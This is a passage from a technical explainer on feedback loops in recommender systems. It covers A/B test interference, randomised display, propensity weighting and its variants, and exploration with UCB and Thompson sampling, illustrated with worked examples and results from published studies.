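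Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, compared four ways of training the models during a test. In the simulation, a video service chose between short and long videos, and the two versions gave different weight to the chance that a viewer would finish a video. Si ran each test 100 times with 1.28 million users. For the estimated difference in the share of short videos, the average error and the spread between runs were, in percentage points:

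| Training during the test | Average error, equal groups | Standard deviation | Average error, 20% on new version | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 |
| No retraining | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Weighted data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When the two groups were the same size, training each version only on its own group's data removed most of the average error, but the result of any single test could still be far off. When only 20% of users had the new version, separating the data was no better than pooling it, even on average. Freezing both models prevents leakage between them, but the test then can't measure how the versions would develop through retraining.

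Si's weighted method trains both versions on all the data but gives more weight to records that the version being trained was likely to produce. Another model estimates the chance that a record came from the new version. If that chance is 80% and the groups are equal in size, the record gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when training the new version and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when training the old one. When the two versions choose similar items, the weights stay close to 1 and little data is wasted.

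Separate training also makes the usual significance tests unreliable. Si ran 100 experiments in which the two versions were identical, so about five should have shown a significant difference at the 5% level. With separate data, 94 showed one in the share of short videos. The usual formula accounts for chance differences between users, but not for the somewhat different recommendations that two copies of a model trained on different data will make to everyone in their groups. There were 45 false alarms with weighted training and four with pooled data.

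Another compromise is to share only some of the records. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for online advertising, where a record exists only if the system chose an ad and won the auction to show it. The new version learns from an old version's record only if it would have ranked the same ad high enough and bid not much less for it. Two settings control how much disagreement the filter allows. In a simulation and a live trial, some settings came closer than either full sharing or full separation to the results of a model trained without interference. The best settings varied, so a company would have to find its own.

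Some tests separate the items as well as the users, so that each group sees only its own part of the catalogue. In Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, this reduced the bias more than separating the training data alone. But it also leaves each person with fewer good matches. Shen, Li and colleagues measured this loss at Snap in *The Price of Isolation* (2026) by giving all groups the same recommender and changing only the share of creators whose content each group could see. When that share fell from 70% to 10%, people spent 12.3% less time viewing the new and unfamiliar content that such tests often study. The effect on the feed as a whole was about a tenth as large.

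Brennan and colleagues also tested a design that keeps all the data but assigns similar users to the same version, so that less of what one version learns is useful to the other. It reduced the bias least of the three designs in that simulation and gave less precise estimates, but it avoided the new errors that come from having less data or fewer items.

### Looking for a loop

A more direct check is to show a few items at random and compare predicted with actual click rates, separately for the random items and the items the model chose. For a group of users that no longer sees cookware, the model would predict clicks on shoes correctly, but it would predict a 0% click rate for randomly shown cookware when the actual rate is 10%. Engineers should sort the random items into ranges of predicted click rate before comparing, because overestimates for some items can cancel out underestimates for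 others.

Low click rates make this slow. At 0.35%, the rate for random items in ZOZOTOWN's largest campaign, it takes about 29,000 impressions to get 100 clicks, and the estimated rate would still have a standard error of about 10% of its value. Collecting that many impressions is practical for a large group of shoppers but not for one person. Also, any model may do worse on items unlike those in its training data, so a gap between the two kinds of items doesn't prove there is a loop. The evidence is stronger if the gap persists through several retrainings. At Pinterest, a different warning sign was that newly trained models couldn't beat the one already in use.

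Engineers can also track how concentrated the recommendations are in each version of the model, for example by counting the different items shown or measuring the share of impressions that go to the most popular ones. But the right amount of variety depends on the person. A feed of only football is fine if the system has good evidence that the person likes little else.

Guo and colleagues' measure takes this into account. For each person, they estimate the probability pᵢ that topic *i* is the one they would find most relevant, including topics the person has never seen. They compare this with qᵢ, the share of recommendations on that topic:

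exploration inefficiency = Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The result is zero if the two match. Suppose the evidence gives cookware and shoes an equal chance of being a shopper's favourite. Using natural logarithms, the inefficiency is 0.51 if 90% of recommendations are for shoes and 1.61 if 99% are. In Meta's control group, inefficiency was higher for more active users. The system had more evidence about which topics might interest them but didn't seem to be recommending those topics, which Guo and colleagues call a classic feedback loop problem. However, they compared different users rather than following the same people through successive versions of the model. The experiment with Amazon records showed that recommendations can also narrow without a loop.

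### Estimating past influence from one table of ratings

If a company has no impression log and can't run new experiments, it may have only a table of who rated what. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to work out from such a table which ratings the recommender influenced. They begin with the equation

R_obs = R_true + H ⊙ (R_obs S)

R_obs is the table of observed ratings, and R_true is the table that would exist without the recommender. S records how similar the items are, so R_obs S gives the recommender's predictions. H contains a 1 wherever a person followed a recommendation and agreed with it, and ⊙ means multiplying the tables cell by cell. Since H and R_true are both unknown, the equation has no unique solution without further assumptions. Sinha and colleagues make five:

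1. The recommender works as in the equation, using similarities between items.
2. A single probability can replace H in each round of recommendations, as if everyone were equally likely to follow any suggestion.
3. The recommender hardly changes each person's average rating or the overall size of each item's ratings.
4. The effects of successive rounds shrink as α, α², α³ and so on, where α is a constant between 0 and 1.
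5. The effects are weak enough that their sum stays finite.

The method then splits the table into separate patterns, such as a tendency for people who like horror to like thrillers too. It does this with a singular value decomposition, which gives each pattern a strength σ. After adjusting for people's averages and the size of each item's ratings, the assumptions imply

σ_obs = σ_true / (1 − α σ_true²)

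With α = 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.5 appears in the ratings with a strength of 0.67, while one with a true strength of 0.9 appears with 4.7. The recommender therefore exaggerates strong patterns much more than weak ones. Solving the equation for σ_true reverses the effect:

σ_true = −1/(2α σ_obs) + √(1/(4α² σ_obs²) + 1/α)

Sinha and colleagues rebuild the table with these corrected strengths and compare it with the original. For each item, they fit a straight line through the observed and corrected ratings and treat ratings far from the line as probably influenced. They base a dataset's overall score on the share of such ratings.

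| Dataset | What could have influenced the ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes, two versions | no recommender | 0.04–0.05 |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | no recommender | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | other people's choices | 0.15 |
| Netflix | recommender | 0.27 |
| MovieLens, three versions | recommender | 0.28–0.38 |

The datasets with recommenders have the highest scores in the table, which is encouraging, but the score does not directly measure a recommender's influence. It is above zero even without a recommender, and it rises when people can see what others have downloaded. Beer and wine ratings scored 0.15 to 0.22, compared with 0.12 for fine foods, a difference that surprised Sinha and colleagues. They suggest that features such as a wine's age may affect many ratings in the same way. If so, the method can mistake a widely shared taste for a recommender's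 influence. They also conclude that Netflix's recommendations probably matched people's tastes better than MovieLens's did, because Netflix scored lower. But Netflix's users may instead have followed recommendations less often.

The assumptions are least realistic when a loop is strong. The third, fourth and fifth require the recommender to be only a secondary influence, so they fail if it has determined most of what people rated over several years. The first fails if advertisers' bids or positions on the page also affect what people see, and the second fails if some people follow recommendations much more than others.

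Even if all five hold, the method can't recover interests that had no effect on the table. The two film viewers from the earlier example have identical rows in the log, so their rows in the corrected table will be identical too.

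## Showing random items and reweighting the logs

If a log contains no evidence of an interest, a shop has to collect new data to find it. One way is randomised display, where some of the items shown are chosen at random, with known probabilities. Pinterest's engineers started using it when their ranking model stopped improving.

### Pinterest's unranked pins

Pinterest's Related Pins originally had no learned ranking model. Engineers trained the first one on users' responses to pins shown in the candidate generator's order, and it made users over 30% more likely to save and click. From then on, the logs recorded responses only to pins that this model ranked highly. Some months later, the engineers trained a model with the same inputs on the latest logs, and it couldn't beat the one already in use.

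Liu and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop, citing Sculley and colleagues. They hypothesize that the new model had learned from a narrow selection of pins but had to rank all of the roughly one thousand candidates. If the first model had correctly learned to put blurry pictures at the bottom, for example, the later logs would contain hardly any of them. A model trained on those logs would have little evidence that blur matters and might rank some blurry pictures near the top. A feedback loop can therefore cause a later model to lose something an earlier model got right, as well as preserve the earlier model's mistakes.

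Pinterest's engineers set aside a small percentage of traffic to collect better data. For these requests, they showed a random sample of pins from all the candidate sources, in random order. Each user got unranked pins on only a small random subset of their requests, so nobody's experience suffered too much. This traffic produced far less training data than the ordinary logs did, but models trained on it performed better.

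Liu and colleagues don't report the share of traffic, the size of the improvement or the number of saves lost on the unranked pages. They also randomized both the selection of pins and their order. Either change could account for some of the improvement, because random selection brought back pins that the old model had ranked low and random order removed position bias.

Another limit is that the remedy randomises only among pins that a candidate generator has already picked, so pins the generators miss don't appear on the random pages either. When the engineers build a new generator, they add its pins to the random traffic for a while before testing it. Otherwise the ranking model might rank the unfamiliar pins badly and make a good generator look poor.

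### What random display costs

ZOZOTOWN's published logs give a better idea of the price. For seven days in late November 2019, the shop used one of two policies for each impression, assigned by chance. One picked items at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, a learning algorithm that adapts to past clicks. Saito and colleagues report these figures for the three campaigns:

| Campaign | Items | Random impressions | Click rate | Thompson sampling impressions | Click rate |
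|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clothing | 80 | 1,374,327 | 0.35% | 12,168,084 | 0.50% |
| Men's | 34 | 452,949 | 0.51% | 4,077,727 | 0.67% |
| Women's | 46 | 864,585 | 0.48% | 7,765,497 | 0.64% |

About one impression in ten was random. In the campaign for all clothing, the random impressions lost the shop about 2,100 clicks, or 3% of what it would have received with Thompson sampling throughout. In the other two campaigns, the loss was about 2.5%.

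In return, each of the 80 items got about 17,000 random impressions and 60 clicks on average, enough to estimate its click rate with a standard error of about 13% of its value. A shop with a billion items would need 17 trillion random impressions to do the same, about 19 times the 900 billion interactions in Fu and colleagues' eight-day sample from Taobao. A large shop can therefore only randomise among broad categories or within a small pool of items.

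The click rate matters as much as the number of items. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) tests a learning method on these logs and identifies the low click rate as the main statistical difficulty.

The two-category shop has much higher click rates, so a test there needs fewer visits. Suppose the shop has wrongly dropped cookware and now shows it on a random 1% of visits. The true click rates are still 10% for cookware and 6% for shoes.

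| | 10,000 impressions | 100,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions of cookware | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected clicks on cookware | 10 | 100 |
| Standard error of cookware's click rate | 3 points | 0.95 points |
| Clicks lost if cookware's true rate were 3% | 3 | 30 |
| Clicks lost if nobody wanted cookware | 6 | 60 |

After 10,000 impressions, the shop's estimate for cookware will usually be between 4% and 16%. That range includes the 6% for shoes, so the result isn't conclusive, but cookware's observed rate has an 88% chance of being above 6%. If it is, a shop that compares only observed rates would start showing cookware again. After 100,000 impressions, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%, and cookware is almost certain to have a higher observed rate than shoes.

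Even if nobody wanted cookware, the shop would lose only 1% of its clicks to the test, since shoes would have got about 600 clicks in 10,000 impressions. The mistake that the test can reveal loses the shop about 400 clicks over the same period.

If nobody wants cookware, showing it 1,000 times loses the shop 60 clicks, whether the test is fast or slow. But if cookware is better, a slow test loses more clicks because the shop keeps showing shoes for longer. At 1% of traffic, the shop needs 100,000 impressions to show cookware 1,000 times, and it loses almost 4,000 clicks by showing shoes in the meantime. At 10%, it needs 10,000 impressions and loses 360 clicks. A short test with more traffic is therefore better than a long one with less, provided the shop can accept a temporary drop in clicks.

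The shop needs more impressions as the number of categories grows. If 1,000 categories share the random 1% of traffic, it needs 10 million impressions in total to show each category 100 times. Even then, it learns only about large groups of shoppers, not individuals.

### Weighting records by their propensity

A propensity is the probability that the logging policy would show a given item to a given person. In the test above, the propensity is 1% for cookware and 99% for shoes. If the shop records these numbers, it can use the log to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

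The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, which gives a record more weight if the display was unlikely. For a log of *n* visits, the estimated click rate of a new policy π is

(1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the information the system had about the shopper, aᵢ is the item it showed, and rᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The denominator π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the propensity, and the numerator is the probability that the new policy would have shown the same item.

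Suppose the new policy is to show cookware on every visit. The numerator is then 1 for cookware and 0 for shoes, so the records of shoes drop out. Each click on cookware counts 1/0.01 = 100 times. With 10 such clicks in 10,000 visits, the estimate is

10 × 100 / 10,000 = 10%,

which is the true rate. The method is right on average because the propensity cancels out. On any visit, the shop shows cookware with probability *p*, the shopper then clicks with probability *r*, and the click counts 1/p times. The expected contribution is p × r × 1/p, or *r*.

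In this example, the shop could get the same answer by dividing 10 clicks by 100 impressions. Weighting becomes useful when propensities differ between shoppers. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 visits come from keen cooks, who see cookware half the time, while everyone else sees it 1% of the time:

| | Visits | Propensity of cookware | Impressions | True click rate | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
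| Keen cooks | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 40% | 200 | 400 |
| Others | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 10% | 9 | 900 |

The raw click rate is 209/590, or 35%, because most of the impressions went to keen cooks. Weighting gives 1,300/10,000, or 13%, which is the correct average for all visitors. The raw rate is the same kind of overestimate that Stitch Fix's model made about shorts in winter.

Engineers can also use the same weights to train a model, by multiplying each record's prediction error by the inverse of its propensity. The model then fits the log roughly as if the items had been chosen at random. This weighting is more accurate in principle, but Stitch Fix's experience with a related correction shows that it doesn't always improve a product.

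The weights depend on accurate propensities. ZOZOTOWN's logs include the probability of showing each item in each position, which the researchers calculated by simulating the shop's own algorithm. Many companies have no such record. In *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems* (2020), Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis note that the method needs a system that chooses partly by chance, covers all possible items and logs its propensities accurately. They add that these conditions are hard to meet in practice.

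If a company has to estimate propensities, errors in those estimates carry over into the results. In the two-category shop, estimating cookware's propensity at 2% instead of 1% would halve its estimated click rate to 5% and put it below shoes again.

In *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2021) work out how accurate the estimates need to be. They study systems that suggest academic papers to cite, where the data records which papers an author cited but not which ones the author saw.

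Gupta and colleagues compare the error from using a wrong propensity with the error from making no correction. Under simplifying assumptions, weighting is still less biased if every estimated propensity is below 1 and above

π / (2 − π),

where π is the true propensity. When π is small, this lower limit is about half the true value. An estimate that is too high leaves part of the original bias in place, but one that is less than half the true value overcorrects so much that the shop would do better with no correction. Guessing too high is therefore safer than guessing too low.

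Display propensities also don't account for whether a shopper looked at the item. If the shop always puts cookware at the bottom of the page, weighting will recover only cookware's click rate in that position. The shop also has to randomise positions, as Pinterest did, or correct for position effects separately.

### Small propensities

Inverse propensity weighting is right on average, but a single estimate can be far from the truth. If cookware has a propensity of 1%, the estimate from 10,000 visits has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the propensity is 0.01% instead, the shop will show cookware about once in 10,000 visits, and each click will count 10,000 times. About 90% of the time there will be no clicks, and the estimate will be 0%. Otherwise it will be at least 100%. These estimates average to the true rate of 10%, but each one is off by at least 10 percentage points.

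A common way to describe the problem is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example with keen cooks, the log contains 590 impressions of cookware, of which 500 have a weight of 2 and 90 have a weight of 100. The effective sample size is only about 111.

*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe this can be even when the propensities are known exactly. The paper simulated 60,000 impressions of 760 videos in 38 categories, using a recommender that strongly favoured some videos and categories for each user. The effective sample size was only 5.3% of the log, or about 3,200 impressions, and about nine for the category with the least data. Weighting by the true propensities left an average error of 5.2 percentage points in the categories' relative appeal. Subtracting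 each user's average from their responses, a much cruder adjustment, left an error of 2.1 points.

The cruder method isn't better in general. It corrects for some users being more enthusiastic than others, but it can't correct for the system picking the best videos in a category. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues used five times as much data, the error from weighting fell by about half.

A recommender that learns efficiently makes its logs harder to reweight. As it gathers evidence that an item is inferior, it shows the item less often, so the item's propensity falls and its weight rises. Kato, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *A Practical Guide of Off-Policy Evaluation for Bandit Problems*, point out that for bandit algorithms with the best possible rate of regret, the variance of the weighted estimate grows without limit. A shop that wants to use its log to evaluate other policies later therefore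 has to give up some clicks.

### Clipping and combining with a model

Engineers often limit the variance by clipping, which means capping the weights. Suppose the two-category shop sets a maximum weight of 20. Each click on cookware now counts 20 times instead of 100, so the estimate falls to

10 × 20 / 10,000 = 2%.

Its standard error also falls, from about 3 points to 0.6. But the estimate for shoes is still 6%, so the shop now has a precise result that ranks the two categories in the wrong order. Clipping reduces the estimates most for rarely shown items, which are the ones the shop needed to correct.

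Self-normalisation, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits, would prevent the error here because every cookware impression has the same weight. It doesn't always work, though. In the example with keen cooks, self-normalised weights with a cap of 20 give 21%, which is better than the raw 35% but still well above the true 13%.

Another way to reduce the variance is to combine weighting with a model's predictions. The doubly robust estimator starts with the predicted click rate and uses the weighted log only to correct it. For a policy that always shows cookware, the estimate is

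q + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − q),

where *q* is the prediction, and the weight wᵢ is 100 for impressions of cookware and 0 for shoes. If the model predicts 8%, the shop would expect 8 clicks in 100 impressions. It gets 10, so the correction is 2 × 100 / 10,000, or 2 points, and the estimate is 10%.

The method gets its name because it converges on the right answer if either the propensities or the predictions converge on their true values. When both are accurate, it can be more precise than weighting alone. In this example, it only reduces the standard error from 3.2 points to 3.0, because even a perfect model can't predict which individual impressions will get a click. Saito and colleagues warn that with a poor model, the combined estimate can have a larger error than weighting alone.

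### Items with no chance of display

If cookware's propensity is zero, the log contains no cookware to reweight. This usually happens under greedy recommendation, where the top item has a propensity of 1 and every other item 0.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, analyse what happens if engineers use the formula anyway. They say that the logging policy has full support for a new policy if it gives a positive probability to everything the new policy might show. Without full support, the weighted estimate is biased by

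−E[ Σ π(a | x) δ(x, a) ],

where the sum covers the items with no chance of display and δ(x, a) is an item's true average reward. The formula in effect gives these items a reward of zero. A larger log doesn't help, and neither does clipping, which reduces variance but not this bias.

Whether zero is too low or too high depends on how the shop scores clicks. If a click scores 1 and no click scores 0, a policy of always showing cookware has an estimated value of 0, the worst possible. The shop could also score a click as 0 and no click as −1. The true averages would be −0.90 for cookware and −0.94 for shoes, but the estimate for cookware would still be 0, now the best possible. With this scoring, a trained model would favour cookware only because the log contains none. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, training can select a policy far worse than the best available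 one.

They compare three ways to avoid this:

- exclude items that had no chance of display, which is safe but makes their exclusion permanent;
- fill in the missing rewards with a model's predictions, which works only as well as the model does;
- allow only policies that seldom choose such items, which they found particularly effective and easy to compute.

All three can prevent a bad policy from looking good, but the shop can't use them to learn whether its shoppers want cookware, since no one has seen any. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) instead proposes using the old log where it has data and learning about the missing options from live users.

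A recommender can avoid zero propensities without picking items uniformly at random. Jadidinejad and colleagues compared always showing the highest-scoring item with drawing items at random according to their scores, which shows higher-scoring items more often but gives every item some chance. They simulated both methods on a Yahoo news log in which the site had displayed articles at random, and kept a record only if the simulated recommender would have picked the article that the site had shown.

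Drawing items by score produced logs that covered more articles. When the logs came from a recommender called BPR that always picked the highest-scoring item, a newly trained BPR model scored slightly better than another model, WARP, 0.852 to 0.839. On the random log, WARP scored higher, 0.240 to 0.222. With items drawn by score, BPR's advantage disappeared. Jadidinejad and colleagues conclude that exploration reduces the effect of the loop, but the margins of error were larger than any of these differences, so the reversal may be due to chance.

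### Adjusting for the previous model

Krauth and colleagues developed the causal adjustment for feedback loops, a form of propensity weighting for recommenders that engineers retrain repeatedly. It relies on the fact that past responses affect what the system shows next only through the model's current estimates. Training that accounts for those estimates can separate the effect of a recommendation from the factors that led the system to make it.

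In the notation introduced earlier, the model at time *s* − 1 chooses the display at time *s*. The adjustment weights each response by the inverse of

P(A(s) | θ(s−1)),

the probability that this particular version of the model would have made that recommendation. The system can calculate this number when it makes the recommendation. An earlier method by Pan and colleagues used the overall probability of seeing an item at each time, which takes a long period of user data to estimate.

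Ordinary weighting requires every possible recommendation to have some chance of being made at every step. That rules out systems that never recommend the same film twice to the same person. Krauth and colleagues relax the requirement by using a response from one time to fill in for times when the recommendation was impossible. They prove that the result is unbiased under three conditions:

1. Recommending an item doesn't affect how people rate other items at the same time, or how other people rate that item.
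2. A person's response to a recommendation follows the same probabilities at all times.
3. Every pair of person and item has a positive chance of being recommended at some time.

The weights are easiest to follow when the system recommends one item to one person at each step and never repeats a pair. Let *N* be the number of possible pairs, *t* the number of recommendations so far, and *p* the probability of the recommendation made at step *s*. Scaled so that a completely random choice has a weight of 1, the weight is

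[1 / (N − s)] × [t − s + (N − t) / ((N − s + 1) p)].

With 100 pairs and ten recommendations so far, the weights for the fifth are:

| Probability of the recommendation | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 1 in 96 (random choice) | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 |

The less likely the model was to make a recommendation, the more weight that recommendation gets. The first term of the sum, t − s, compensates for the system being unable to recommend the pair again after step *s*.

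Krauth and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. In one, 3,000 users each received one recommendation in each of 30 rounds from a catalogue of 1,000 items. The models learned from the first 20 rounds and then predicted ratings for randomly chosen items:

| Correction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.001 |
| Weighting by item popularity | 1.990 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 1.896 |
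| Causal adjustment | 1.818 |

The causal adjustment reduced the error by 9%. However, the simulated conditions favored weighting methods. After the first round, each of a user's 100 highest-ranked items was only ten times as likely to be recommended as each of the other 900, so almost half of the recommendations came from outside the top 100. By contrast, only about a thousand of the billion items on Taobao's feed are candidates for each request, and most of the others have almost no chance of appearing.

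In two other simulations, reweighting also made predictions more accurate than training without a correction, but a model trained on randomly chosen items was even more accurate in most cases. This is expected, since showing random items directly provides the data that reweighting has to estimate from a skewed log.

The adjustment made different people's recommendations less similar in a simulation based on film ratings, but more similar in another. Training on random items also made them more similar in the second simulation, so Krauth and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop didn't cause the similarity there.

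A real shop would violate each of the three conditions to some extent. Products on a page compete for clicks, so showing a good pan can reduce the clicks on the shoes beside it. Tastes change, although the method can be extended to a model that allows for this. A greedy recommender may give some pairs no chance of being shown. The causal argument also assumes that nothing else affects both the display and the response. If a shop promotes boots whenever snow is forecast, snow raises both the number of boots on the page and the interest in them, so the probabilities would have to take the forecast into account.

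### Combining random data with ordinary logs

Random display produces fair data but little of it, so recent methods try to combine it with the ordinary logs, which are skewed but plentiful. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which runs on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. With a small fixed probability, the platform inserts a randomly chosen video at a random position in a user's feed. It does this permanently, so the random data keeps up with new videos and changing interests.

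ConAlign trains two neural networks. The first learns from the ordinary logs. The second learns from responses to the random videos. It also receives the first network's internal representation of each user and video, which helps it learn from much less data. Only the second network's scores determine the recommendations.

A network trained mainly on random data can become less accurate on the videos that the feed normally shows. To limit this, the training adds a penalty to the second network's prediction error:

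L_d + λ × 1[ℓ_b < ℓ_d] × |h_d − h_b|

L_d is the second network's error on the random data, and |h_d − h_b| is the difference between the two networks' internal descriptions. The bracket equals 1 if the first network predicts the record better (ℓ_b < ℓ_d) and 0 otherwise. The second network therefore moves towards the first only on records where the bracket is 1, and the constant λ sets how strongly.

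An experiment on song ratings from Yahoo shows what each part contributes. The scores measure how reliably a model ranks items a user liked above items the user didn't, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking:

| Training | Score on ordinary data | Score on random data |
|---|---|---|
| First network only | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Second network, no penalty | 0.629 | 0.683 |
| Second network, penalty on all records | 0.653 | 0.672 |
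| ConAlign | 0.654 | 0.684 |

Nearly all the improvement on random data comes from training on random data. The penalty mainly recovers accuracy on ordinary data. Applying the penalty to every record reduces the improvement, probably because the first network then also passes on errors it learned from the skewed log.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also compared ConAlign with propensity weighting on three public datasets. These are the scores on random data:

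| Method | Coats | Songs | Short videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.665 | 0.646 | 0.562 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.674 | 0.644 | 0.542 |
| Doubly robust | 0.684 | 0.645 | 0.466 |
| ConAlign | 0.686 | 0.684 | 0.637 |

Weighting helped for coats, made almost no difference for songs and made results worse for short videos, where the doubly robust method was worse than guessing. The researchers had to estimate the propensities, so the results show that a correction with estimated propensities can be worse than none, but not how well weighting would work with accurately logged ones.

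The offline comparison is less clear evidence that a little random data is enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used half of the available random ratings of coats and songs for training, so random ratings were about a third of the training data for coats and a ninth for songs. *Invariant debiasing learning for recommendation via biased imputation* (2024) describes a stricter test on the same two datasets, in which the methods that use random data train on only 5% of it.

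The live test used 10% of Kuaishou's users. Compared with the existing system, ConAlign increased the number of videos people watched to the end by 0.28% and the number of daily users by 0.07%. The number of categories in which a user gave enough positive responses to count as an interest rose by 0.10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.18%. This suggests that ConAlign found a few interests the existing system had missed, but the effect was tiny. Time spent watching didn't change significantly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't report how often the platform inserts random videos or what it loses by doing so, so the net benefit is unclear.

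Random data can also correct summaries of an ordinary log without retraining the recommender. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used Kuaishou's KuaiRand dataset to compare how much of each video people watched. Across the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, people watched an average of 34% of a video in the ordinary feed and 13% when it was inserted at random.

A good recommender should produce some of this gap. As with Stitch Fix's shorts, the higher figure misleads only if someone reads it as a measure of appeal to everyone. The gap doesn't measure how good the recommender is either, because the two logs can also differ in where and when items were shown.

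Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured the gap for each category from 22 to 30 April 2022 and used it to correct the ordinary averages for the first eight days of May. They then compared the corrected averages with the random insertions from those days. The average error was 18.5 percentage points without a correction, 5.3 points after subtracting the same amount from every category, and 2.5 points with a separate correction for each category. So a correction from one period of random display can remain useful for at least another week.

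The order of the categories needed less correction. Over the whole period, the rankings from the ordinary and random logs had a correlation of 0.78 before any adjustment. Adjusting for differences between users brought the averages much closer together, but it didn't reliably improve the choice of the top 5, 10 or 20 categories. A company that only wants to know which categories are popular overall may gain little from such an adjustment.

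Pinterest has since developed ways to make its models depend less on an item's past exposure. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *PinEqualizer* that the company's models relied heavily on how many clicks and saves a pin already had, so they tended to underestimate new pins and overestimate old ones. The engineers now hide some of these counts at random during training so that the model learns more from the pin's content. Hiding each count independently worked better than hiding them all at once.

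This uses up no impressions. Gudmundsson and colleagues say that better predictions for new pins reduce how much deliberate exploration Pinterest needs, but they still use both. Together with other changes since 2024, the system increased impressions of new content by 350%. That figure measures how much more new content people saw, not how much better the model predicts what each of them likes.

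## Exploration guided by uncertainty

Random display gives every item the same chance of being shown, including items whose click rates the shop already knows well. A shop can learn more from the same number of impressions by exploring items it has little evidence about. In the two-category shop, that means showing cookware again while it has only ten impressions, and stopping once there is enough evidence that shoppers don't want it. Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling are two standard algorithms that do this.

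### Two algorithms

The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, scores each item by the highest click rate that is still plausible given its record. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the D-Optimal Online Experiment Design for Recommender Selection*, a paper from Walmart, give a common version:

1. Take the item's observed click rate.
2. Add a bonus of √(ln(1/δ) / n), where *n* is the item's number of impressions and δ is a small constant.
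3. Show the item with the highest total, record the response and repeat.

Suppose δ is 5%, cookware has no clicks in 10 impressions, and shoes have a 6% click rate after 10,000. The bonus is 55 percentage points for cookware and 1.7 for shoes. Adding it to the click rates gives totals of 55% and 7.7%, so the shop shows cookware again. If nobody ever clicks on cookware, its total falls below that of shoes after about 500 impressions, by which time the shop has lost about 30 clicks it would have gotten by showing shoes. The bonus is this large because the formula allows for any outcomes between 0 and 1, while clicks at low rates vary much less. With a fixed δ, a long run of bad luck can still make the shop stop showing cookware permanently, so many versions let the bonus grow slowly with the total number of visits.

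Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson, makes a random choice that depends on the evidence:

1. For each item, keep a probability distribution over its possible click rates, written Beta(α, β).
2. On each visit, draw one click rate at random from each item's distribution.
3. Show the item with the highest draw.
4. Add 1 to that item's α if the shopper clicks, or 1 to its β if not.

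The mean of the distribution is α / (α + β), and the distribution narrows as the two numbers grow. The starting values are the prior, which represents what the shop expects before it has any data. With a Beta(1, 19) prior, the shop expects a click rate of 5%. After ten impressions without a click, cookware has Beta(1, 29) and a mean of 1/30, or 3.3%. That is below the 6% for shoes, so a greedy system would drop cookware. But a random draw from Beta(1, 29) exceeds 6% with probability

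0.94²⁹ ≈ 17%.

The estimate for shoes is so precise that its draws are always close to 6%. The draw for cookware is higher on about one visit in six, and the shop shows cookware on those visits. Each time a shopper sees cookware and doesn't click, the chance of showing it again falls. If the next shopper who sees it clicks, the chance rises to 46%.

Here is how Thompson sampling compares with showing cookware on a random 1% of visits, starting after the ten misses:

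| | Thompson sampling | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of visits until the first click, if cookware's true rate is 10% | 140 | 1,000 |
| Cookware impressions in 10,000 visits, if nobody wants it | about 75 | 100 |
| Cookware impressions in 100,000 visits, if nobody wants it | about 110 | 1,000 |

Thompson sampling finds the mistake sooner than the random test does and almost stops testing if there is no mistake, while the random test continues at the same rate from the first day to the last.

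This advantage may be smaller in a short campaign. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) compares Thompson sampling with equal allocation in a simulation based on open rates from a live test. The two methods identified a winner about equally well, and the paper concludes that the main benefit of adapting was losing fewer opens during exploration. The simulation had only three batches of traffic, and the first was always split equally, so Thompson sampling had little opportunity to adapt.

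### How the prior changes the result

The 17% depends heavily on the prior. The table shows four priors after the same ten misses:

| Prior | Expected click rate before any data | Mean after ten misses | Chance that a draw exceeds 6% | Average wait until cookware's next impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 51% | 2 visits |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 3.3% | 17% | 6 visits |
| Beta(5, 95) | 5% | 4.5% | 21% | 5 visits |
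| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 850 visits |

Beta(5, 95) has the same mean as Beta(1, 19) but counts as five times as much evidence, so ten misses change it less. Beta(1, 99) sets the expected click rate for cookware too low. If the true rate is 10%, the shop will need about 20,000 visits on average to get its first click on cookware, compared with 140 under Beta(1, 19). In theory, Thompson sampling always has some chance of showing any item, but with a bad enough prior it may do no better in practice than greedy recommendation.

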